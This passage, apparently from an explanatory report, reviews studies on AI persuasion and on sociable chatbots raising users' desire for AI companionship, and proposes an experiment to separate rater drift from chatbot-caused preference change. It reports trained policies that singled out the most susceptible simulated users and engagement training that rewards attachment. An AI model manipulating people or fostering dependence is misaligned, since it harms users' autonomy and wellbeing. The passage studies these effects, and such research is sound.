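AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come more from information than from psychological insight. After coaching, the experts recruited by Hackenburg and colleagues could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that the number of factual claims in a message mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring to the listener, although studies disagree about tailoring. Persuading someone with factual claims may be legitimate if the claims are true.

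The direction of influence may matter too. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but could not make them more confident.

In all of these experiments, researchers instructed the chatbots to persuade people. Ordinary chatbots get no such instruction, so the experiments are a poor guide to how much influence a reward model might cause by accident. An average can also hide large changes in a few people, and the policies that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users singled out the most susceptible.

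People's preferences about chatbots can change even when the chatbot isn't instructed to persuade them. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants who used a sociable chatbot for a month scored about 6 points higher out of 100 on wanting to seek AI companionship in future than those who used a formal one. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no such effect a month later. About 23% of the daily users came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, and the sociable versions produced roughly one extra case of this for every 23 people. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that sharing feelings with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. Participants made that choice right after the conversation, so the effect may not last.

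These shifts are modest, but training a system on continued use would reward shifts in the same direction, and nobody had trained these chatbots to produce them.

A developer could measure such effects before deciding whether to follow them. It would randomly assign raters to use the chatbot for several months or go without it, and have both groups judge the same pairs of responses at the start and the end. Suppose support for a chatty style rises from 50% to 55% among raters without the chatbot, and from 50% to 70% among those with it. Then 5 points of the 20-point rise are drift, and the other 15 come from using the chatbot. Some of those 15 points may reflect people discovering that a chatty explanation helps them understand, and others may reflect people who have simply grown attached, so the developer would still have to ask raters why their preferences changed.
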